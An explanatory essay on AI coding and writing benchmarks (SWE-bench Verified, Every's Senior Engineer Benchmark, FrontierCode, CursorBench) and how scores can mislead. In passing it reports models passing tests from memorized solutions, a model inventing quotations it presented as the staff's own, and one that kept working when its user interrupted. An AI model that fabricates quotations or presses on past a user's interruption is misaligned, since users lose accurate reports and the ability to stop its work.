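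These faults also make it harder to interpret the agreement between makers' and outsiders' scores. When Epoch tests an open model through an outside host, it often has to experiment until it can reproduce a known score, which may well be the maker's. A tester who gets 60% where the maker got 80% will look for a fault in the setup, and will usually be right to, but one who gets 82% has less reason to look. This would pull independent scores toward published ones even if nobody intended it. It may have contributed to the close match in the GPQA comparison, where at least three of the models were open.

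### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

A maker and an outside reviewer can also agree on a score that no longer means much. To create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers check 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark and kept 500 good ones. Makers came to report SWE-bench Verified scores routinely when they launched models. By early 2026, the best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to flaws in the models or in the benchmark.

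Its engineers audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One task, for example, requires a program to read Python's type hints, but its tests look for a function called get_annotation. That name isn't in the description, and a correct solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things that weren't part of the task. One such task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests come from a repair that fixed three.

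About 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, are faulty, not counting any among the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't audit. Epoch AI had earlier put the error rate at 5% to 10%. If no model could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the leading models were already scoring close to that.

A model can still pass a faulty task if its training data included the answer. The tasks come from public code that makers commonly use for training. OpenAI first noticed the problem in GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 tasks that seemed nearly impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option called edit_only that the description didn't call for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included that option and the approximate version of the software that introduced it.

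To find out how far the problem went, the company had GPT-5 question three models about every task for up to 15 turns each, trying to draw out details that could have come only from training. A separate AI judge checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models reproduced parts of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 wrote out the original repair for one task after seeing a short piece of the task's description. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash gave details of a task from its identification number alone. The audit gives no estimate of how many points contamination added to any model's score.

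Contamination and faulty tests make each other worse. Near the top of the scale, a model that remembered what the tests required could outscore a better programmer that didn't. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and asked other makers to stop too. It recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found some contamination but no model that could reproduce a complete repair. Anthropic nevertheless published SWE-bench Verified scores for Mythos and Claude Opus 4.7.

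Ordinary independent testing would not have exposed any of this. Epoch takes precautions against cheating, such as cutting off network access and deleting the later history of each program, but it can't delete what a model learned in training. An outsider who repeated the benchmark perfectly would have reproduced the inflated score. Finding the faults required a close reading of individual tasks. A maker did that reading and published evidence against its own model as well as its rivals'.

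### Which tests, and under what conditions

Makers choose which results to publish, so the public record is patchy. Lin and Lin (2026), in *Balance of Benchmarks*, collected 5,371 scores that makers had reported for 354 versions of their models on 148 benchmarks. These scores cover only 10.3% of the possible combinations, or about 15 benchmarks per version. Artificial Analysis, which chooses its tests before it knows which models will score best, has filled 64.2% of a comparable grid of models and 14 benchmarks. Many of the makers' benchmarks didn't exist when the older models came out, which explains some of the gaps. But a buyer comparing two models will often find that their makers reported different tests.

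The choice of test can decide which model looks better. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than expected from their overall capability, and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Gemini models did better than expected on GeoBench, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse than expected on SWE-bench Verified.

Two models' scores on the same test may come from different conditions. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined a random sample of 40 from 64 technical reports on open models. Makers had rerun all the rival models under one setup for only eight of the reports. For 22, they had copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. Eight reports included some evaluation by a third party. Two AI models extracted these facts, and a third settled their disagreements. A program confirmed that every supporting quotation was real,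 but no human had checked how the models coded the reports. The sample excludes the leading closed models, such as Claude and Gemini, and the many open models that have no paper.

Copying a rival's score doesn't necessarily favor the maker that copies it. The rival probably got that score under conditions that suited its own model, and a maker that reran the test might get a lower one, as outsiders often do. The report on Mistral 7B is one of the eight that reran everything, but it used Mistral's own testing software, which could be biased. Türkoğlu mainly complains that readers can't tell which scores are copied, so they don't know whether a gap comes from the models or the tests.

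A maker's scores for its own successive models may not be comparable either. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a post by the person who wrote about SWE-bench Verified for OpenAI, traces how Anthropic's method on that benchmark changed. Anthropic tested one Claude model on 489 tasks with three tools. For Claude 4, it used all 500 tasks, dropped one of the tools and turned off the model's extended reasoning. It averaged Opus 4.5's results over five attempts, then turned reasoning back on for Opus 4.6 and averaged over 25. The Opus 4.6 system card lists several models' scores in one table, but the post argues that only two of those scores are comparable. OpenAI was more consistent, but because it used 477 tasks throughout, its scores were never quite comparable with Anthropic's.

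The same post offers an innocent explanation. The weeks before a launch are chaotic, and if three of ten planned runs fail, a company that is ready to release its model may report an average over five. This seems more plausible than a scheme, particularly since Anthropic disclosed the changes, though readers who see only the headline number will miss them.

There is little evidence that makers invent their scores. Outsiders who have repeated simple tests have mostly got the same results, and the large gaps on complicated tests have ordinary technical causes, some of them on the outsider's side. Readers have better reason to doubt the comparisons that makers build from those scores. If a maker lists its own model at 85% and a rival's at 82%, the 85% is probably a fair report of what the maker measured, but the 82% may come from a different harness, a different set of tasks or another company's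 launch post. The maker might also have left out the whole row if the rival had scored higher.

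## How does Every test a new model?

Every's staff get a new model before its release, use it for their own jobs, usually for about a week, and publish their individual opinions on release day. They mostly ignore the maker's benchmarks. Every's *Vibe Check*, the page that collects the older reviews, has entries going back to May 2025 and the tagline "Taste-testing new models." The theme of the series is the contrast between test results and practical use, as in a July 2025 headline that Grok 4 had aced its exams but the real world was a different story. Every has since built its own tests with numerical scores, so its recent reviews mix opinion with measurement.

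### A week of ordinary work

*Vibe Check* (Parrott, 2026) describes how Every's staff tried GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Naveen Naidu, who develops the dictation app Monologue, had a bug in the feature that records notes. GPT-5.5 had failed several times to find the cause, even at extra-high effort. Sol traced the fault through the existing code and fixed it. This is only one bug, but Naidu needed it fixed anyway, and GPT-5.5's failures gave him a baseline for Sol.

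Arielle Shipper, Every's head of operations, gave three models the same prompt, which asked them to find an email, reconcile its 46 attached data files with an existing spreadsheet, and then do some analysis that required judgment. GPT-5.5 asked where the email was, although she had named the sender. Fable 5 proposed a useful summary tab but asked her to move the files to Google Drive first. Sol read the files, found that information was missing, and asked seven questions, each with a recommended answer she could approve or correct. A benchmark that scores only the finished spreadsheet would give no credit for those questions. Late in the testing, though, she found that Sol had made a serious calculation error on another job, which shook her confidence in the model.

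Comparisons like hers test the app as well as the model. The staff mostly used Sol inside OpenAI's Codex, and a model's ability to open an attachment may depend on what the app connects it to. This matters little to a subscriber, who buys the two together, but a company that plans to put the model in its own software should be more careful with the result.

Every's reviews also compare the maker's claims with the staff's own experience. Its September review of Fable 5.1 went through Anthropic's main claims this way. Anthropic had promised more reliable work on long assignments. Kieran Klaassen, an engineer at Every, agreed, because the new model had built a better copy of Every's document editor, Proof, than Fable 5 had. The staff also agreed with Anthropic that the writing was clearer, but found that the model still exceeded the word counts they set. Anthropic estimated that typical bills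 would fall by about 25% compared with Fable 5. Every hadn't measured that, but it had compared Fable 5.1 with a different model, Claude Opus 5, and found that Fable 5.1 used less than half as many tokens in Every's Slack assistant. Every also didn't run the safety tests behind Anthropic's claim that the model was less likely to ignore constraints, but Klaassen reported that at Extra-high effort the model sometimes kept working when he interrupted to ask what it was doing.

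Every's testing is a useful corrective to a launch post, mainly because Every admits which claims it couldn't check. The evidence for the claims it did confirm is thin, and for long assignments it is mostly one engineer's opinion of two programs. Anthropic also chose the claims, so a weakness it left out of its announcement would come to light only if somebody ran into it in their ordinary work.

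### The Reach Test

Every calls its rating system the Reach Test, after the question of which model each person reaches for. Each tester chooses one of four ratings and explains it briefly, under their own name and a joking job description. The ratings run from "Paradigm shift" at the top to "Trash release" at the bottom. The two in between are for a release that excites the tester and for a model that is acceptable but not for daily use. Nine people rated Sol and five rated Fable 5.1, and the reviews don't average the ratings.

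Keeping the verdicts separate is probably wise. When Every tested Fable 5, its most experienced AI users thought the model changed what they could do on their hardest tasks, while less experienced users struggled to find a use for it. An average would have put the model somewhere in the middle, which would not have matched anyone's opinion. With signed verdicts, a reader who writes for a living can look for Parrott's and skip Klaassen's.

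The ratings are hard to compare from one release to the next, however, because they depend on more than how well the model performed. Dan Shipper said he gave Fable 5.1 the top rating partly because Anthropic had been doing so badly before. Mike Taylor, who builds many of Every's tests, said the model hadn't really failed at anything he tried, but he was saving his gold medal for something better. The same review ends with another reason, that he was waiting for a lower price. The testers are also colleagues who discuss a model while they test it, so five favorable verdicts from them are weaker evidence than five from strangers would be.

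The reviews of Sol and Fable 5.1 both end with advice about when to use the model and when to have another on hand. In the Fable 5.1 review, Every recommended Opus 5 or Sol for briefs with hard limits on length or format. The one-line verdicts on GPT-6.2 and Fable 5.2 from November also combine praise with a reservation, as does the one on Google's Carbon. Every called Carbon a stronger coder and a win for Google's loyalists, but noted that Fable 5.2 had just raised the standard again.

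### Scores for writing, consulting and code

Every's writing test uses the company's own articles. A model might write the introduction to Shipper's essay "After Automation," or fill in a missing passage that defines AI slop. Every compares the result with the published version, measures how hard the result is to read, and looks for phrases typical of AI writing. In a separate test, models edited 20 old drafts, and a staff member checked how many of their changes matched those Kate Lee, the editor in chief, had made. Fable 5.1 found her exact edits about as often as Opus 5 did, in less than half the time, but then discarded about half of what it had found.

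Sol came last of six models on the writing test, yet the staff overwhelmingly preferred it to Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 for daily writing. Parrott explains that in the test a model gets little to work with and must produce a finished piece, whereas she gives it style guides and samples and then keeps correcting it. She wrote her review of Sol with its help, going through 24 drafts in six to eight hours. Her explanation is plausible, since a fast model that takes direction well could easily be more useful as an assistant even if it writes worse on its own. If she is right, the score is of little use to readers who work as she does. The comparison with published articles also favors models that make the choices Every's editors would make, which other publications may not want.

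Some of the most useful findings are simple counts, because readers can see what they imply for their own work without knowing or trusting the reviewer's taste. For example, Taylor asked Fable 5.1 to write a Vibe Check with eight to 12 exact quotations from the staff. It included 43, and five of the 27 that Every could check weren't in the source.

Taylor's consulting test has 12 tasks, including dashboards, a slide deck and a roleplayed interview. Sol scored 100 on six of the more structured tasks but only 44 on a blog post and 33 on the interview. Fable 5.1 scored 93 on the slide deck and 53 on the interview, and Taylor considered that interview score basically a failure. Separate task scores are more useful here than an overall mark would be, because someone who needs dashboards can ignore the interview score.

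For code, Klaassen asks each new model to rebuild Proof from a single prompt. Fable 5, Sol and Fable 5.1 all produced a working version. Sol took about a third as long as Fable 5, though Shipper preferred Fable 5's design. Now that several models pass, the testers compare them on speed and on their opinions of the result. Klaassen also has a routine called LFG, in which the model plans, writes, reviews and tests software with no person involved. Every's LFGBench, a set of coding tasks, shares the name. The Fable 5.1 review has no LFG score, only Klaassen's view that the model struck the right balance between having opinions and doing the work.

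### A benchmark for each employee

In September 2026, Every began building a personal benchmark for each employee. Shipper's idea is to test models on specific parts of one person's job and score them by that person's own standard. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5 had scored 96% and 93% on a test of graduate-level science questions, but *Evals for Everyone* (Every, 2026) argues that no public benchmark can measure whether a model puts commas where you would.

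The tests are built from corrections that people already give to AI. For example, an editor who keeps deleting the same kind of opening sentence could write a check for it and run that check on every new model. Taylor ran his own benchmark and concluded that a smaller model could handle much of his daily work. Switching could save money, and the score tables published at a model's launch would not have helped him make that decision.

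Personal benchmarks could fix a weakness of the Reach Test. If Taylor gives every model the same tasks, he can compare a December release with a September one without relying on his memory or mood. But personal benchmarks made from old corrections can catch only the mistakes that earlier models made, and a new model may fail in a new way. The scores also describe one person's standards, so most readers would gain more from copying Taylor's method than from reading his results.

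### The Senior Engineer Benchmark

Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) tests a model on one large job from the company's own business, repairing Proof, a program that lets several people edit a document at the same time. Users created more than 4,000 documents after Proof launched, but repeated crashes interrupted their work. Several parts of the program each kept a record of the document, and any of them could change what counted as the real text, which caused the crashes as well as duplicate documents and inconsistent data. A senior engineer would choose one record as the authority, send every change through it, and delete the code that supported the others. A model that only patches the bugs one at a time doesn't get a good score.

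Every gives each model the same copy of the code, frozen as it stood on March 17, 2026. It forbids the model to use the web, GitHub or production logs, so that the model can't look up how people later repaired the program. The opening prompt reads like a message from an exasperated founder, who calls the code "vibecoded slop" (vibecoding means letting an AI write a program without much checking), complains that the program keeps going down, and asks how the model would structure the system if it could start again. The prompt asks only for a plan, and an operator then gives further instructions to get the model to build it.

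Human senior engineers did the same job, and Every used two of their rewrites to calibrate the scale. One kept within the existing system's constraints and was tested thoroughly against past failures. The other had a smaller core built from scratch and a clearer design, but covered less of what the old system did. They scored 96 and 89, apparently in that order.

Graders award up to 100 points in six categories. Version 1.0, from June 2026, has results for four models:

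| What the graders look for | Points | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A clear rule about which record is the authority, and a focused plan | 20 | 17 | 15 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| A smaller system, with the old machinery gone | 25 | 24 | 15 | 20 | 2 |
| Every kind of change goes through the authority | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| No unfinished parts, surviving rival records or needless additions | 17 | 13 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
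| Proof that the new system works and that past failures stay fixed | 25 | 24 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Saved changes survive restarts and cleanup | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 91 | 63 | 62.5 | 33.5 |

Only the total scores are official. Every didn't publish the graders' original worksheets for the models. It later reconstructed the category scores from the evidence it had kept, and made them add up to the totals. The category scores are still the best available guide to where each model gained and lost points, but readers can't use them to check the totals independently.

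The benchmark gives models a real job that is much larger than fixing a single bug. Graders read the plan and the code, and treat passing tests only as supporting evidence, so a model can't get a high score by writing easy tests and passing them. This also avoids the fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where narrow tests rejected correct solutions. The human scores give readers a point of comparison, and two quite different human designs both scored well, which suggests that the rubric allows more than one right answer. Every also publishes the opening prompt, the follow-up instructions, the effort settings and a frank list of limitations, which is more than makers and outside testers usually disclose.

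Fable 5 scored between the two human rewrites, but that doesn't make it as good as a senior engineer. The human rewrites were bound to score well because Every calibrated the rubric on them. The comparison also covers only one job, and an operator told the model when to continue.

### Half a point

When Opus 4.8 came out in May 2026, Every's *Vibe Check* (2026) said it topped the Senior Engineer Benchmark. In its newsletter, Every called the model the best at senior-engineer coding, with 63 points against 62 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 actually scored 62.5, so the lead was half a point.

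The graders can't reliably measure a difference as small as the one between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They are AI models themselves, and Every reports the score each one gave Opus 4.7. A grader running on Opus gave it 29, and one running on OpenAI's Codex gave the same work 38. That 9-point difference is 18 times the gap between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Every used the average, 33.5. The Opus grader gave the lower score, so there is no sign here that it favored its own model family.

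The order also depends on how Every weighted the categories. GPT-5.5 earned 80% of the points for simplification and 28% of those for proof of correctness, while Opus 4.8 earned 60% and 56%. Every made both categories worth 25 points, but no engineering principle makes that more correct than 27 for simplification and 23 for proof of correctness. With the 27 and 23 split and the same percentages, GPT-5.5 would have won by about half a point.

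GPT-5.5 carried out a plan that Opus 4.7 had written, so its score of 62.5 reflects the work of both models. GPT-5.5 still received 16.5 of the 20 points for planning, four more than Opus 4.7 received in its own run. In its newsletter on GPT-5.5, Every called this the model's "best run," which implies that other runs scored lower. Every doesn't explain how it selected the official run for each of the other models. If it used a typical run for Opus 4.8 and the best one for GPT-5.5, the comparison favored GPT-5.5. The real difference between these two models could be several points in either direction, so their scores don't establish a ranking or a tie.

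### How much of Fable 5's lead survives?

Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 28 points, so it would take much larger grading errors to reverse their order. Even if the graders scored Fable 5 nine points too high and Opus 4.8 nine points too low, Fable 5 would still lead, 82 to 72.

Fable 5 also ran at a higher effort setting (max) than Opus 4.8 (extra-high). Effort matters on this job, because Every found that Opus 4.8's score "drops significantly" at lower settings. But that doesn't show how Opus 4.8 would have scored at a higher setting, and more effort can even hurt, as when Fable 5.2 scored lower at Max than at Xhigh on FrontierCode 2.0. The higher setting probably helped Fable 5, but by an unknown amount.

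The follow-up instructions are a more specific worry. The operator told Fable 5 to run the verification suites and then audit every rule in its plan against the code and tests. This is close to what the graders reward under proof of correctness, where Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 24 to 14. The prompt could therefore have contributed to ten points of Fable 5's 28-point lead. Without that category, Fable 5 still leads by 67 to 49 out of 75.

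The operator also helped Opus 4.8 by telling it to remove the old paths by which other records could change the document, which is central to two categories worth a combined 42 points. Fable 5 scored 37 of those points without that instruction in its follow-up prompt, while Opus 4.8 scored 23. The difference in prompts should have narrowed this gap, so Fable 5's real advantage in these categories may be larger than 14 points.

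Assuming the worst case on both counts would erase Fable 5's lead, but that is too harsh. The lead is 18 points without the correctness category, and two grading errors of nine points each would cancel it. However, both errors would have to favor Fable 5, and some of the graders' disagreement was presumably about correctness, which this calculation already excludes.

A harder problem is that each model has only one official run. On a long job, a bad decision in the first hour can spoil everything after it, and the same model might make a better one the next day. Every acknowledges that it hasn't estimated this variation. If the two models were equally good, their scores would need a standard deviation of about ten points between runs for chance to produce a 28-point gap even one time in 20. That much variation is possible on a job this long, especially if someone selects the runs, but it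 would be surprising.

Fable 5 was therefore probably better than Opus 4.8 at this job, though the size of its advantage is much less certain than the scores make it look. In July, several of Every's staff were still giving Fable 5 their largest and vaguest assignments, which also suggests it was better. But they knew the scores by then, so their preference isn't wholly separate evidence. Fable 5 cost about twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, and the leaderboard doesn't show what any of the runs cost, so readers can't tell from it whether the advantage was worth the price.

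### A better model with a lower score

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 56 on the benchmark in July, six and a half points below GPT-5.5. Yet the staff found Sol substantially better than GPT-5.5 for daily coding. The plan that Opus 4.7 wrote for GPT-5.5 may partly explain this mismatch.

Parrott blames Sol's lower score on its tendency to build too much. Sol completed the rewrite but added about 12,900 lines of code across four cooperating processes. Each addition had a clear reason, but together they recreated much of the complexity the rewrite was supposed to remove. Shipper reviewed the result and traced almost the whole gap between Sol and Fable 5 to the two categories that reward simplicity and penalize unnecessary machinery. Parrott puts that gap at 34 points, because her review gives Fable 5 a score of 90 instead of 91. Fable 5 earned 37 of the 42 points in those categories, so Sol must have earned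 only a few of them and nearly matched Fable 5 on everything else.

Every thinks a score of 56 is too low for Sol, and Parrott says the model is close to Fable 5 but not quite at its level. She may be right about Sol in general, since overbuilding does less harm on most other jobs. The low score still seems fair for this one, because Proof had crashed from too much overlapping machinery. But if two models that are close can score 34 points apart, Fable 5's 28-point lead over Opus 4.8 doesn't measure how much more useful it would be on other work. Correcting a score because it surprised the model's users is also risky. If reviewers question only the surprising results, the benchmark will gradually come to match their impressions and will no longer be much of a check on them.

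Every last updated the benchmark's page on June 9, and Sol isn't on it. Sol's score appeared only in the review, without the category scores or follow-up instructions that the page gives for the other four models. The September review of Fable 5.1 has no Senior Engineer score. The benchmark may already be too easy for the newest models. Fable 5 scored five points below the better human rewrite and nine below a perfect score, so a successor could beat it by at most nine points. The two graders' scores for Opus 4.7 differed by at least that much.

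## How do companies that build on AI models turn their own work into benchmarks?

The company Every built its Senior Engineer Benchmark from a single repair job. Companies that sell coding tools have a steadier supply of material, because programmers bring them new jobs every day and may leave if the results are bad. Cursor sells such a tool, which runs on models from all the major makers. *Working at the frontier*, Anthropic's customer story about Cursor, describes how Cursor engineer Nate Schmidt studies the ways models fail. His work includes finding out what makes a developer quietly switch away from a model mid-task, which he couldn't learn from a maker's score table.

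Choosing the wrong model also costs money. On Cursor's own test in July 2026, Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort setting scored 72.9% and cost $18.02 a task, while GPT-5.5 at extra-high effort scored 64.3% and cost $4.37. At those rates, 10,000 tasks would cost about $180,000 with Fable 5 and $44,000 with GPT-5.5, so a company with many users needs to know which jobs justify the more expensive model.

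Makers have some of these advantages too, since Anthropic and OpenAI sell their own coding tools. But a company like Cursor can run rival makers' models on the same jobs in the same software, and it has a commercial reason to do so. If it only wants to pick a model, it can keep its tests rough and private. A benchmark that outsiders will trust takes far more work, as Cognition's FrontierCode shows.

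### Would the maintainer merge it?

Cognition, which sells an AI agent called Devin that writes software, released the first version of FrontierCode on June 8, 2026. The benchmark tests whether a model's change to an open-source program would satisfy the program's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Introducing FrontierCode* that the first generation of coding benchmarks checked only whether the code works. They cite experiments by METR in which models with high scores on such benchmarks often wrote changes that human maintainers wouldn't have accepted.

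More than 20 maintainers wrote the 150 tasks, drawing on 36 open-source projects. They spent over 40 hours on each task, which would come to more than 6,000 hours in total. Each task's author also tested its grading, first by trying to pass with a deliberately wrong solution, and then by writing a correct solution unlike the expected one to see whether it would still pass. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task.

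The model gets a short description of the job, about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, plus the project's rules on testing and style. It has to work out everything else from the code, as a human contributor would.

The maintainer sorts the grading criteria into blockers, which a change must meet before a maintainer would merge it (such as producing the right result), and non-blockers, such as readability. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that meets them all earns a weighted score across the whole list. If a model tries a task five times, fails a blocker on three tries, and earns 90% and 80% on the other two, its score for that task is the average, 34%.

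Cognition runs each model five times at every effort setting, averages the five runs, and reports the setting with the best average. This slightly favors models with more settings, because the highest of several noisy averages is usually a little too high.

### How the grading works

Many of the criteria are ordinary software tests, and an AI model judges softer qualities, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions. Cognition also uses three less common methods.

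The first applies to the tests that a model writes for its own change. The grader runs them on the old, broken program, where they must fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the problem. This takes little effort and catches empty tests, but a test can also fail on the old program for a trivial reason, such as calling a function that didn't exist yet.

Another method limits the scope of a change. The grader checks which files the model edited and how many lines it changed, and an AI model sometimes checks that the changes stay within one part of a file.

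The last method deals with a fault that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, where tests rejected correct solutions that used an unexpected function name. An AI model edits the reference tests or the program so that the names and error messages match, and then the tests run as usual. However, the model could change a test so much that a wrong solution passes. Lu and colleagues give no error rate for this step.

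### The LOG_WARNING task

Cognition has published one example task, taken from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The model has to write a function called LOG_WARNING and use it for every warning. The function must add the prefix "warning:" itself and always print to standard error, the channel programs use for messages about problems.

Models make mistakes on warnings that span several lines. The maintainer wants one call to LOG_WARNING with all the lines chained to it. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used LOG_WARNING for the first line and sent the rest straight to standard error. Users would see the same text either way, but if somebody later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, only the first line of each warning would go to the file. The maintainer made this a blocker, so Opus's solution gets zero.

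No test of the program's current behavior could have caught this fault, and a careful engineer would want to fix it. But a zero seems harsh, because a maintainer who liked the rest of the change would probably ask for a correction, which the model could make in a minute. FrontierCode doesn't let the model revise its work after review, so its scores matter most to people who leave an agent to work alone.

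Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, collected 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used AI agents inside JetBrains' programming tools. Only a third of the sessions had three or more messages from the user, but in those, people kept switching between questions about the code, planning, review and repairs, which a single-prompt benchmark doesn't imitate. Splitting benchmark tasks into steps might not change the scores much, however. When Titov tried it on 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks, the cost roughly doubled, but the number of tasks the agents solved didn't change consistently.

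### What does "81% fewer errors" mean?

Cognition advertises FrontierCode's accuracy with the figure 81%, but Lu and colleagues use it for two different claims. They say FrontierCode has an 81% lower rate of false positives than SWE-Bench Pro, meaning that it accepts wrong solutions less often. They also say it makes 81% fewer misclassifications than "other leading benchmarks," and they define misclassifications to include rejecting correct solutions as well. Both claims could be true by coincidence, but one of them is probably loosely worded.

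Cognition measured the reduction itself by analyzing models' attempts. A reduction of that size would be valuable. If SWE-Bench Pro accepted 10% of wrong solutions (an invented figure) and FrontierCode accepted 1.9%, a model that failed 87 of 100 tasks would get almost nine undeserved passes on the first benchmark and fewer than two on the second. The best model scores only 13%, so nine undeserved passes could easily change the ranking.

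To count the errors, though, someone has to decide which solutions are wrong, and Lu and colleagues don't say who did this or by what standard. Opus's answer to the LOG_WARNING task scored zero, which is an error if the answer is judged only by what the program does. But the zero is right by the maintainer's standard, and a benchmark that accepted the answer would be wrong. If Cognition used the maintainers' standard throughout, FrontierCode had a large advantage over a benchmark that never tried to meet it.

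FrontierCode probably makes fewer errors, given how much work went into each task. But its tasks are private, so outsiders can't check the 81% figure.

### The June results

Lu and colleagues conclude from their low error rate that FrontierCode gives "the most accurate ranking currently available." This doesn't follow, because a benchmark with perfect grading can still rank models wrongly if it has too few tasks.

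In June 2026, Opus 4.8 led on the 50 hardest tasks, a set called Diamond, with 13.4%. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7%. Running each task five times reduces random variation between attempts, but not the variation that comes from which 50 tasks the maintainers happened to write. The variation from task selection could give the seven-point gap between Opus and GPT-5.5 a standard error of up to about six points, though probably less, since models tend to find the same tasks hard. The newsletter Latent Space listed questions about variance and reproducibility among the first reactions to the benchmark.

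SWE-Bench Pro ranked the same three models in the same order as FrontierCode. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives its scores as 69.2% for Opus 4.8, 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. In June, then, FrontierCode didn't change which of these models looked best, but it showed something the SWE-Bench Pro scores didn't suggest: Opus 4.8 failed most of the time on hard jobs when a maintainer set the standard.

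The choice of task set also affects how far apart the models look. Diamond sits inside a set of the 100 hardest tasks, called Main, which sits inside the full set of 150, called Extended:

| Model | Diamond (%) | Main (%) | Extended (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4 | 34.3 | 51.8 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8 | 16 | 37 |

If every task counts equally and each model's best effort setting was the same for all three sets, Opus must have scored about 87% on the 50 easiest tasks, and Kimi, the best open model, about 79%. Opus therefore looks three and a half times as good as Kimi on Diamond but only slightly better on the easy tasks. Someone promoting an expensive model can quote the Diamond results, and someone promoting a cheap one can quote the results on the easy tasks.

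### Version 2.0

FrontierCode's tasks come from public projects, so the real repair may be online. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* explains that the second version gives a zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution. A model may also have seen the repair in training. In 40% of the original tasks, Cognition's reference solution was the same as the change the project had merged. In version 2.0, which Cognition released on October 27, 2026, the share is 20%.

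Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a broader and harder test than version 1.1. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and also include fixing security flaws and making programs faster. They have 43% more blocking criteria, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code. The new criteria put more weight on thoroughness. For example, if a task's description mentions a bug in one part of the program and a related part has the same bug, the model has to find and fix both.

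| Model | Version 1.1 (%) | Version 2.0 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6 | 45.5 | −9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3 | 42.8 | −10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0 | 23.9 | −26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6 | 28.6 | −19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5 | 26.3 | −21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0 | 24.3 | −22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 17.7 | −26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9 | 19.3 | −24.6 |

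The gap between the best and worst of these eight models grew from under 11 points to almost 28. The top two kept their places, but Cognition's SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth. About seven weeks earlier, the company's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) had promoted the model as within one point of Fable 5.1 on the old version. The wider gaps make it easier to tell the models apart, but they don't prove that the new ranking is more accurate for any particular user, since a test can also spread models out by penalizing faults that the user doesn't mind.

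Small gaps between scores still need checking. Epoch AI reports that the version 1.1 results came from several harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Devin. If the version 2.0 results did too, part of Opus 5.5's 2.7-point lead over GPT-6 Astra could come from the harness rather than the model.

### Tests made from users' requests

Cursor takes the tasks for its benchmark, CursorBench, from real sessions with its own software. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that led to it. This gives Cursor a request in an engineer's own words and the code the engineer kept, so the company doesn't have to pay a maintainer to spend 40 hours inventing a task.

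The requests are also much less tidy than those a benchmark author would write. In one task, the model gets only the error report from a crash and the word "fix." In another, the user blames the wrong part of the program, and the testers check whether the model objects or goes along with the mistake.

| | FrontierCode 2.0 | CursorBench |
|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Maintainers of open-source projects write them | Real requests to Cursor's software |
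| Instructions to the model | A short description and the project's rules | Often vague or mistaken |
| Scoring | Blockers, then a weighted list of criteria | A correctness score |
| Are the tasks public? | No, apart from examples | No |
| Published results | Score at the best effort setting, with cost | Score, cost, tokens and steps at each setting |

Publishing results for every effort setting, rather than only each model's best score, shows buyers where a lower setting could save them money. On CursorBench 4.0, Cursor reports that Opus 5.5 scores 57.8% at Max, at a cost of $13.43 a task, and 56.0% at High, at $3.97. Moving from Max to High would save a buyer 70% and lower the score by less than two points.

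Cursor can also check its benchmark against its customers' behavior. TestingCatalog's *Cursor debuts CursorBench-3 to evaluate coding agents* reports that the company runs controlled experiments with live users to find cases where a model's score and developers' satisfaction diverge. FrontierCode relies on maintainers' opinions of what they would merge, a reasonable substitute for observing users directly.

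But real requests represent only the people who made them. According to *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability*, Cursor's own engineers made the requests. Programmers at a bank may need quite different things. Titov compared long sessions from three public collections and found that they differed markedly in length, mix of tasks, and how users moved from one task to the next. Titov concludes that no single mix is realistic for everyone, and that benchmark authors should name the use they have in mind.

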